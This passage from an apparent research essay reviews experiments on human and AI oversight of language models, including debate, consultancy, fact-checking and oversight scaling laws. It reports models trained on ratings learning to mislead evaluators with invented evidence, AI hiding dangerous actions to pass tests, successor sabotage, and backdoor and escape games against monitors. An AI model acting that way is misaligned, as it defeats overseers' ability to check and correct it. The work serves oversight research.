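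Their own informal trials showed how easily such experiments go wrong. In one, two people argued about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only one pixel of it. The honest debater usually won, but judges could also find the right answer by asking both sides to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent details that fast. An AI would not have that difficulty. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar because she had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding, so judges were allowed to ask questions in the next debate.

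### Arguments too long to refute

Beth Barnes and Christiano ran a larger set of human debates at OpenAI in 2020, mostly on physics puzzles with surprising answers. These debates exposed a problem that Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments, described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). A dishonest debater makes a long argument with many parts. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can say with confidence which part contains the mistake.

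Suppose a liar's argument has 20 steps and one is wrong. The honest debater has to name a step for the judge to examine, and if they all look equally plausible to her, she picks a sound one 95% of the time. The judge then finds no error and sides with the liar. The judge could instead rule against any long argument that the other side disputes, but then a liar could defeat a long, correct argument just by disputing it. Barnes and Christiano had already made debaters divide their arguments into explicit smaller claims, and the problem remained. Factored cognition has a similar weakness.

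Michael's group saw few such arguments in their own debates, which were about short stories. A quotation can often settle a dispute about a story, but a physics puzzle has no text to quote.

### Sandwiching

By 2022 chatbots could answer questions well enough for experimenters to use them in place of human experts. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra had proposed sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable AI, except that experts can check afterwards whether they succeeded.

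Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first such experiment at Anthropic. Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each of two sets of 100 multiple-choice questions. One set came from MMLU, which has exam questions on subjects from history to medicine. The other came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes for each question. They could chat freely with the model.

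| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Long stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model clearly did better than either the model alone or they themselves did without it. They learned to trust it on facts and distrust its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer separately and cleared the conversation in between so that the model could not simply repeat itself.

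However, Bowman's group left out one participant from each task because they scored so well without the model (84% and 89%). This was reasonable for a test of non-experts, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which overseers of a more capable AI could not do. They were too confident, and exam answers given 99% confidence in the group vote were right 81% of the time.

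### Debates at New York University

Bowman's laboratory at New York University meanwhile began testing debate with people on both sides. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. They then gave 194 Mechanical Turk workers 90 seconds with each story. Workers who also saw quotations the writers had picked did better than those who saw only the story. Adding the writers' arguments gave no further improvement, and a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung, Apple and the US National Science Foundation funded the work.

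Real debaters answer each other, so the group added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time they selected the 16 best judges from a pool of 32 and gave them up to five minutes. Judges were right 75% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

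Michael's group changed the setup so that judges saw only the passages of the story that debaters quoted, could question the debaters, and chose when to end the debate. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team and six of the researchers.

The group compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). They also finished debates faster, and saw only about 3.5% of the story on average. In the consultancies, dishonest experts fooled them 40% of the time, often by withholding the key passage.

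The group also ranked judges by a score that rewards honest confidence:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer at the end, and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, while one who gives the right answer only 5% scores about −4.3. On average, judges of human debates scored −0.89 and judges of human consultancies −1.24. Consultancy judges would have scored better on average by saying 50% and stopping at once, even though they picked the right answer three times out of four. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the 1.24 points they lost, and most of the rest came from overconfidence.

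Judges got about two dozen debates wrong, often because of mistakes that they or the honest debater could have avoided. In 46% of these debates the honest debater did not use good evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. In a quarter, the judge ended the debate after one round, before the honest debater could respond to a lie. Better training or a minimum number of rounds might prevent some of these errors.

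The result is encouraging but narrow. The group introduced consultancy only partway through the project, so the two settings had different mixes of judges, although the difference in accuracy remained after correcting for this. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges were about equally accurate with debate and consultancy (78% and 80%). GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Open Philanthropy, the Schmidts and the National Science Foundation funded the work, and OpenAI gave the group free use of GPT-4.

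### Better debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used better models that argued more persuasively, again about stories that the judge could not see. Human judges were right 88% of the time after an AI debate and 60% of the time with no help. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Judges followed stronger consultants more often, including when the consultants were wrong. The Long-Term Future Fund had helped pay for Khan's computing.

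It is less clear that judges need the two sides to reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used another AI model as the judge and compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer without replies from either side. On easy questions, the judge's accuracy was 73.5% with a single consultant, 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On hard questions, it was 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7% respectively. Most of the gain over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides.

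Judges also have no reason to hold strong opinions in advance about stories set on spaceships. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) chose claims about COVID-19 and recruited both people who broadly accepted mainstream views on it and people who were sceptical. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% before debate to 70% afterwards across 448 debates, but fell slightly, from 61% to 60%, across 448 consultancies. This is useful evidence that debate can help people who already have a view, although 70% accuracy is still far from reliable.

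### When the judge knows what the AI thinks

Consultancy is an odd comparison because nobody would ask advice from an expert who is wrong half the time. An overseer would more likely ask the best model available, which chooses its own answer and is usually right. Researchers call this open consultancy. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 75%, so a method has to beat 75% to be worth using.

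Recchia and colleagues, funded by Open Philanthropy, tested two methods against this standard and presented the work at the AAAI conference in January 2026. In their online experiment, participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, which was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers.

Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, and the model's original answer was wrong on exactly one of them. On that question, 72 participants got the right answer. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, about one in five of all participants, the person found the mistake by questioning the model, either catching it in a contradiction or working out the answer from what it told them. Judging from the totals, suspicion also led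 participants to reject roughly 18% of the model's correct answers. That lost them about 100 right answers, more than the 72 they gained.

The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers followed it less readily and did better on the questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. A £6 bonus for good questioning technique made no difference either.

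Recchia's group then gave people far more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. They paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, and half also got a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. Paying each person $840 or more cost at least $89,000, equal to more than a fifth of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant to Recchia's company.

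The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to be useful. More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and even among those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. They seem to have taken support for any one of its claims as support for its conclusion, a form of confirmation bias.

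Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen it. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer held the best researchers back, but an oversight team might gain more from finding strong researchers than from giving everyone an assistant. In 2019, Irving and Askell suggested searching for "superjudges", inspired by the amateur forecasters who outperform professionals.

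Recchia's group also reanalyzed the data from Bowman's experiment. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly, both in the original data and in a repeat of the experiment. This suggests that many of them answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted what the model said.

A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gain. A participant who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among the four options on the rest would score 43 + 57/4, or about 57%, as Bowman's participants did alone. If she instead copies the model on the questions she can't answer, and it is right on 57% of them, the same as its score when asked directly, she would score 43 + 0.57 × 57, or about 75%. People with the model scored the same, and she could do so without noticing any of its mistakes. If the model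 knew everything she did, this strategy would give her no advantage over the model alone.

The calculation assumes that she always knows which questions she can answer, and that the model does as well on the questions she cannot answer as on the ones she can. People may also have talked longer about harder questions. The explanation does not fit the stories, where people gained even though longer conversations made no difference. There they could check the model's claims by searching the text for a phrase it had mentioned.

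### Models that learn to mislead their raters

No one had trained the model in these experiments to persuade the participants. Developers who train models on human ratings do something close to that, because the training rewards whatever raters approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training of this kind makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. People judged answers the model gave before and after the training, on questions about QuALITY stories and on programming problems, with three to ten minutes for each.

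After training, people approved more answers, but the answers were not correct any more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. The trained model used selected or invented evidence to support wrong answers about the stories. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that the evaluators wrote.

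Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, so this is some of the strongest evidence for studying human raters. Open Philanthropy preferred experiments of this kind in its 2025 call for proposals. But the evaluators had limited time, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect would remain if they had an hour or a better way to check.

### Helping raters check facts

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for safe AI, which includes both giving raters AI help and dividing the work between raters and AI. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas in *Human-AI Complementarity* on a job that companies already pay people to do, checking whether a chatbot's sentence is accurate.

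Researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and built an AI that searched the web and gave a verdict on each. The AI made 50 attempts per sentence and chose the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people recruited through Prolific was right 80.6%.

The people were still useful where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, adding about 31 correct verdicts.

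Jain's group then tested nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. Only one, among the least directive, clearly improved on no help. It showed raters the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the hidden verdict was right, and was no worse than without help when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, neither misled raters nor helped them, perhaps because there was so much to read.

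When raters saw the evidence, their majority vote reached 84.5% on the uncertain sentences, which raised the combined total to 91.3%. Some of this gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, experienced raters did much better without help, and the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse. Dividing the work still reached 90.3%, which was better than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured its benefit, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

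Dividing the work this way also means that people don't see the mistakes the AI is confident about, just as they miss what an automated check lets through if it shows them only what it blocks. The figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the sentences it was confident about, or about three-quarters of the mistakes left in the best version. Better help for raters cannot reduce these mistakes, and a model that learned to be confidently wrong would make more of them.

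The paper describes this kind of oversight as fundamentally an HCI problem. Studying it took a large company's resources, including hundreds of paid raters in each of several rounds and expert labels for nearly 2,000 sentences.

### Models as stand-in judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a weaker AI model in their place. This reverses what Irving and Askell proposed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used only model judges, which let them compare debate and consultancy on many kinds of task. When the stronger model chose which answer to argue for, debate had no consistent advantage over consultancy. Judges did better with debate when the model chose the wrong answer, and worse when it chose the right one.

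Recchia's group found the same benefit in people who read arguments for both answers, but not the same drawback, so in that case the model judges' results were a good guide only to where the method would help.

Other comparisons between human and model judges gave mixed results. In Khan's experiments, people judged debates more accurately than the weaker models did (88% against 76%), although both were 28 points more accurate than with no help. In Rahman's, a model judge did about as well as people on the COVID-19 claims (70%), and did better (78.5%) when the researchers gave it a human-like background and beliefs. Even when people and models are equally accurate on average, they may fall for different arguments, and those are the arguments that training would exploit.

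A model judge may also have seen the story before. Michael's group pointed out that QuALITY's stories are public and have probably appeared in models' training data. A model that has memorized how a story ends can pick the right answer without following the debate.

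## Whether findings about today's users will transfer

The judges in these experiments faced a model that knew more than they did about one story or one legal question. A donor could raise the transfer objection, which is that such experiments, and older studies of pilots and airport screeners, may reveal little about people who will supervise an AI that is better than them at nearly everything.

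The full argument is that the risk that matters comes from systems far more capable than their overseers, that studies of today's users depend on conditions that will disappear, and that AI systems will do most of the overseeing by then. The conclusion is that money is better spent on studying models than on studying people. Researchers have defended the first three claims in print. The conclusion is mostly implied by the experiments they propose and the grants donors make, and nobody seems to have published the whole argument as a reason not to fund research on people.

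### Systems far more capable than their overseers

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that alignment methods rely on human supervision, and that people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. He complained that many researchers were working on techniques that would predictably fail with such models. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes current research as alignment "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman.

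The best reason to concentrate on far more capable systems is that mistakes with them may be permanent. Today a company can withdraw a flawed model and learn from what went wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this will not always be possible. If an over-optimistic safety assessment leads a company to release a dangerous system, the harm may come before anyone finds the error.

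But people could make the decisive mistake earlier, while overseeing an AI much closer to their own ability. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, argues in the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that a misaligned model would not need to take over the world itself, because it could help design its successor and pass on its own aims if the people checking its work missed the sabotage.

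Researchers can also test part of the future case now, because AI already outperforms most of its users at mathematics and programming. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, doubts that a giant team of average Mechanical Turk workers could assess new research in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI debates about it. String theorists might be in the same position when faced with superhuman work in their own field. His guess about the workers is discouraging, but an experimenter could test it with existing string theory papers.

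### Conditions that may not last

People often improve on an AI's answers because they know something it does not. This may explain why Bowman's participants beat the model on exam questions. Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as models improve.

People can still add to AI judgments on some oversight tasks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception by an AI and deciding whether an agent's plan was safe. The vote of three raters on each item was right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right 65.3% of the time. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would have scored 78%. The researchers picked tasks on which models do badly, so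 people would probably add less on other tasks.

Other conditions may be less likely to last. Today's AI systems mostly make unintentional mistakes, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call expected "incompetent failures" to fade as models improve. A capable AI might instead hide what it is doing. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who passed drug tests while doping. A good test result may mean that developers made the AI safe, or that it learned to hide dangerous actions.

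Overseers also need output they can read, at a speed they can follow. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bowkis and colleagues add that an argument for the safety of a superhuman system might use concepts that no person can follow. A better display would not help an overseer who cannot understand the argument.

These are good reasons to expect many current results to become outdated, especially those about how to help people check facts or question a chatbot. They are much weaker reasons to dismiss findings about attention because, as Gaube and colleagues note, the limits of human cognition constrain oversight, and a better model does not change those limits.

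Better AI can make these findings matter more. When five actions in 1,000 were dangerous, the reviewer in the earlier example raised about twelve false alarms for each danger she caught. If the agent improves until only five actions in 100,000 are dangerous, and her hit and false alarm rates stay the same, she will raise nearly 1,200 for each danger she catches. She will almost certainly start flagging fewer actions or stop reading them.

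Findings that people oversee AI poorly transfer better to dishonest AI than findings that they oversee it well. People who catch an honest AI's mistakes might still miss deliberate ones. But if tired, busy reviewers approve dangerous commands that nobody has disguised, they will hardly do better against an AI that disguises them or waits until the reviewers are tired.

### When AI does most of the overseeing

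A company might respond by taking people out of routine checking. Anthropic's automated check already stopped far more planted commands than its 1,053 testers did. Bodkin's group also cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

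The more ambitious plan is to use each generation of AI to oversee the next. One commenter under Hubinger's post argued that an aligned model can help align a slightly more capable successor, which can then do the same. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope but thought the gap between generations would keep growing. Another commenter replied that the gap is roughly constant, because scores that compare models with each other rise steadily. Hubinger pointed instead to revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, both of which have grown exponentially.

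Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what such gaps do to oversight. They had language models play games in which a guard tries to catch or contain an opponent. They rated every model in each role with the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, then

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

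| Game | Guard's task | As models became more capable | Estimated success against an opponent 400 points more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both roles improved, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious code hidden in a program | Both improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
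| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | Guards improved, opponents barely did | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. All the figures assume that developers bridge the gap in the best number of steps, with each model becoming the guard for the next, and every step has to succeed.

Adding intermediate steps of oversight helps only if the task favours the guard. Suppose a guard beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time, and ratings in the game rise one point for each point of general ability. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, the guard wins 50% of the time. If the guard instead oversees a model halfway between them, which in turn oversees the opponent, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. If the task doesn't favour the guard, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and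 the two steps together succeed only 6%.

The games are simple, and the researchers only prompted the opponents to misbehave. In the code game, more capable attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they did not hide them better. No person played any of the games, so the results do not show how quickly human guards would fall behind.

People still matter in a chain of AI overseers, because someone has to check the first one. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 77% of the time. If people succeed only 60% of the time at the first step, the chain's success rate falls to 49%, even if the four later steps still succeed 95% of the time. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic still relies extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

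Human judgment also affects AI overseers through training. Jain and colleagues point out that a developer who switches to AI raters may still use people to train and evaluate them, or to write the rules they apply. Suppose human raters overlook a command that deletes backups in a script, and a developer trains an AI rater on their choices. The AI rater may learn to overlook such commands too, then approve scripts containing them as training data for the next model. Adding more AI overseers will not fix this if they make the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

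Safety arguments already assume that people can do this job. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for models it deploys inside the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the case assumes these systems will be overseen at least as well as human employees are, a baseline the reviewers called "asserted, not demonstrated". They also warned that oversight is no longer an independent safeguard if AI helps write the monitors and logging systems that later watch it.

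### People or models

People's poor record at overseeing algorithms gives some support to the conclusion about money. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot provide this oversight and that the policies can create a false sense of security. If decades of research have not made people good supervisors, a donor might reasonably expect little from a few million dollars more of research.

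Bowkis and colleagues come closest to saying this in print. They list ways to improve human judgment, such as training judges, designing better review screens and organising structured group discussion, but expect these to be insufficient because human judgment is "fundamentally limited". Geoffrey Irving, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the 2019 call for social scientists. The paper still proposes experiments with people, so he has not abandoned that approach.

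Models are also much cheaper to experiment on than people. Experimenters can use a weaker model as the judge, run thousands of trials overnight, and repeat them when a better model is released.

But a person is better than a second model at catching what the first model missed. On items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, an ideal referee would have scored 78% to 79% choosing between people and one model, and 75% choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, because the two models made more of the same mistakes.

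People can also improve. In Jain's fact-checking study, individual raters working without help were right 75.1% of the time at first and 82.7% in a later round, after practice. Weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds, which would exaggerate the gain. But a gain of more than seven points is large for a change that needed no new technology. For comparison, the AI rater scored 87.7%.

The case for spending on people is weaker for tools. Shi's group tried two kinds of AI help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, an AI broke the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

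| | Raters alone | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Right when Sonnet was wrong (three possible answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Right when Gemini was wrong (task in parts) | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Recognised unsafe agent plans | 89.7% | 81.2% and 84.9% |

Raters with help did better when the model was right but corrected far fewer of its mistakes, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers did not treat these comparisons as a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop in corrections. Still, a donor who had funded either tool would have ended up with overseers who agree with the AI more often.

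### Whether to trust AI that does safety research

Many researchers expect AI to do much of the work of making its successors safe. If that happens, people may stop reading most experiments, but somebody will still have to decide whether the evidence justifies releasing the next model.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work has a score that goes up or down. Ordinary science relies on experiments, and on mathematics that others can verify. Conceptual research, his term for work such as deciding which threats to worry about or whether a safety case is complete, depends mainly on people thinking and arguing. He is fairly optimistic about automating safety experiments but more worried about conceptual work, where experts have a poor record of reaching agreement.

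He also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A researcher who reviews a colleague's paper usually has good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. She may have no such reason with an AI, so she has to examine the work itself more closely, and there is also more of it to read.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why her task will be hard even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone:

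- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might put a test for hidden goals in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model under test.
- Ten AI-written papers may all rely on the same assumption, so they are worth much less than ten independent ones.

The last problem, counting papers that share an assumption as independent evidence, can change a decision. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. She then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of danger is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds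 are 2 to 1 and the chance of danger is 33%. She can mistake the second case for the first even if every experiment is correct.

Some developers may eventually hand safety research over to AI entirely. Carlsmith notes that this is a separate step from building an AI that matches the best human researchers, because people could still supervise such an AI. People would also decide whether to hand over the work, probably after reading summaries the AI helped write.

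Bodkin and colleagues want to test whether the people responsible understand what they approve. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI research and question its human contributors, who must explain it without AI help. If the contributors cannot, work on that research stops until they can. The proposal rests partly on a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Nobody has tested whether the same is true of researchers who supervise hundreds of agents.

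### Which findings have carried over

Researchers have now run enough experiments with chatbots and agents to compare older findings with newer ones. The comparison is rough because both the tasks and the machines differ.

| Status | Finding | Earlier evidence | Evidence with newer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Busy people stop checking a reliable machine | Simulated flights, 1993 | Testers approved most dangerous commands |
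| Held | People follow a machine's wrong advice | Simulated flights, 1999 | Raters with AI help corrected fewer errors |
| Probably held | Skill or effort declines when a machine does the work | Process control, 1983 | Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI |
| Failed | A non-expert with a chatbot beats the chatbot | Exam questions, 2022 | 71% against 75% on specialist questions |
| Failed | Sending people the AI's least confident answers improves accuracy | Fact-checking, 2025 | An average loss of 0.3 points on safety tasks |
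| Failed | Showing raters the AI's evidence helps them | Fact-checking, 2025 | No measurable gain after raters had practised |
| Untested | Planted errors make people better at reviewing agents | Airports use planted images | None |
| Untested | Practice without AI keeps supervisors skilled | Bainbridge's proposal | None that gave feedback on mistakes |
| Untested | People can tell sound AI safety research from misleading research | None | None |

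The 0.3-point loss is an average over 260 ways of deciding whether to use the person's answer or the AI's, each compared with whichever of the two was better alone. Some of these methods improved accuracy, but the average was a loss because a model's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough.

Complacency has clearly carried over to AI use, and some users describe it themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their programming study. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

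Findings about how people fail have held for decades, but ways of helping them have sometimes stopped working within a year or two. This partly supports the transfer objection, since a donor who funds a better review screen may get one that works with only one generation of models. Research on people would also have to be repeated with each new model, as safety testing of the models already is. But the lasting findings are the ones a safety plan most needs to take into account, and donors can get many of them free from old journals. New money is better spent on measuring how large these weaknesses are in actual oversight work and testing whether any remedy still works when AI improves.

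### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test this by giving people the same job with several generations of AI. Carlsmith and Bowkis's group both suggest using finished research whose results appeared after a model's training ended. The experimenters know the right answer, but the AI does not. A suitable experiment might run as follows:

1. Collect finished AI safety projects with known results, and have a model write up each one from the original data.
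2. Leave half the reports sound. Put one serious error in each of the others, some from mistakes the model made itself and some from a model instructed to hide them.
3. Give reviewers the best AI help available, and randomly assign half of them to extra measures from human factors. These could include training on the AI's typical mistakes, immediate feedback on planted errors, a limited pace and a written verdict before seeing the AI's.
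4. Have an AI reviewer check the same reports alone.
5. Repeat with three or four generations of models, and with both specialists and non-specialists.

The main result would be the share of serious errors that people catch at a given rate of false alarms. Measures of attention would not be a suitable substitute, because Dissanayake's group found that neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably showed who would find a defect.

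If the extra measures raise the share of errors people catch from 20% to 30%, that is a gain of about 94 Elo points under Engels's formula. If each new generation of AI is 50 points better at getting errors past reviewers, the gain lasts about two generations. If AI does not improve at this, as the debaters in Engels's experiment did not, the gain could last much longer.

If the transfer objection is right, the benefit will shrink towards zero as models improve, or the AI reviewer alone will catch everything the people catch. Either result would be a strong reason to spend the money on models. The objection is wrong for this kind of work if the benefit persists and people keep finding errors the AI reviewer misses.

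The experimenters should also record how much harm each missed error would cause. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. If companies give AI more dangerous work each year, that gap could widen even while reviewers catch the same share of errors.

Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 flawed reports in each group. With an equal number of sound reports, two groups and four generations, that comes to about 4,600 reviews, or $460,000 at $100 each. Testing whether the benefit had halved between two generations would take about eight times as many reviews in each generation, or roughly $1.9 million in total. Writing the reports and recruiting specialists would add to the cost, but the total could still fit within the $5 million limit for a single grant in Open Philanthropy's 2025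 call.

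## Why this work was filed under usability or present-day harm

Any AI risk donor would recognise a trial of people reviewing AI safety reports as safety research. But most studies of people using AI involve hiring managers, doctors or shoppers, so a funder has to classify them before deciding whether to pay for them.

### One trial, three readers

*Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible trial of over-reliance on AI. Hiring managers assess job candidates, either alone or with a chatbot that summarises applications, answers questions and scores how likely each candidate is to succeed. A researcher could test whether explanations reduce over-reliance by adding a third group whose chatbot also gives reasons for its scores.

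One of the proposed measures is the weight of advice, which psychologists usually calculate as

weight of advice = (final score − first score) ÷ (AI's score − first score).

If a manager first scores a candidate 50, then sees the chatbot's score of 80 and settles on 65, the manager has given the chatbot's advice a weight of 0.5. Ideally, the weight would be 1 when the chatbot is right and 0 when it is wrong. Suppose explanations raise the average weight from 0.5 to 0.7 when the chatbot is right, and from 0.4 to 0.6 when it is wrong.

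| Reader | What matters in the result | How the reader classifies the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Company selling the chatbot | Managers use the advice more | Product design |
| Funder of AI ethics | Whether the wrong scores that managers now follow disadvantage women | Fairness or consumer harm |
| AI risk donor | Whether a model could learn to write explanations that get wrong answers approved | Safety, but only if the researcher tests this |

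Ibrahim and colleagues designed a trial that measures how much the chatbot's influence differs between groups such as men and women, which is relevant to the ethics funder. None of its measures address the AI risk donor's concerns. Ibrahim and colleagues classify the main harm as falling on the manager, who may lose autonomy or regret the decision.

Donors and AI companies accepted studies with human participants as safety research when the task was dangerous enough. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine published evaluations of people doing harmful tasks with AI, such as planning a biological attack. It recommends reporting the result as an uplift ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. The ratio was 1.15 in an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, which could easily be chance, and 2.5 in an Anthropic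 trial of Claude Opus 4. The hiring trial also compares people with and without AI, and it looks like a different kind of research only because of its task.

A donor who wants to prevent catastrophes can reasonably sort studies by how bad the outcome could be, but this doesn't show which studies are relevant to oversight. Oversight depends on how well a careful person can check a dangerous AI. The hiring trial is closer to that question than uplift trials are, because it measures how often people reject wrong advice, while uplift trials measure how much an AI helps a dangerous person.

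### Critch's ranking

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch scored ten areas of AI research for researchers who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective".

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 |
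| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Computational social choice (group decisions) | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 4/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 3/10 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Agent foundations (theory of decision-making) | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Learning with several AI agents | 2/10 | 4/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 1/10 |
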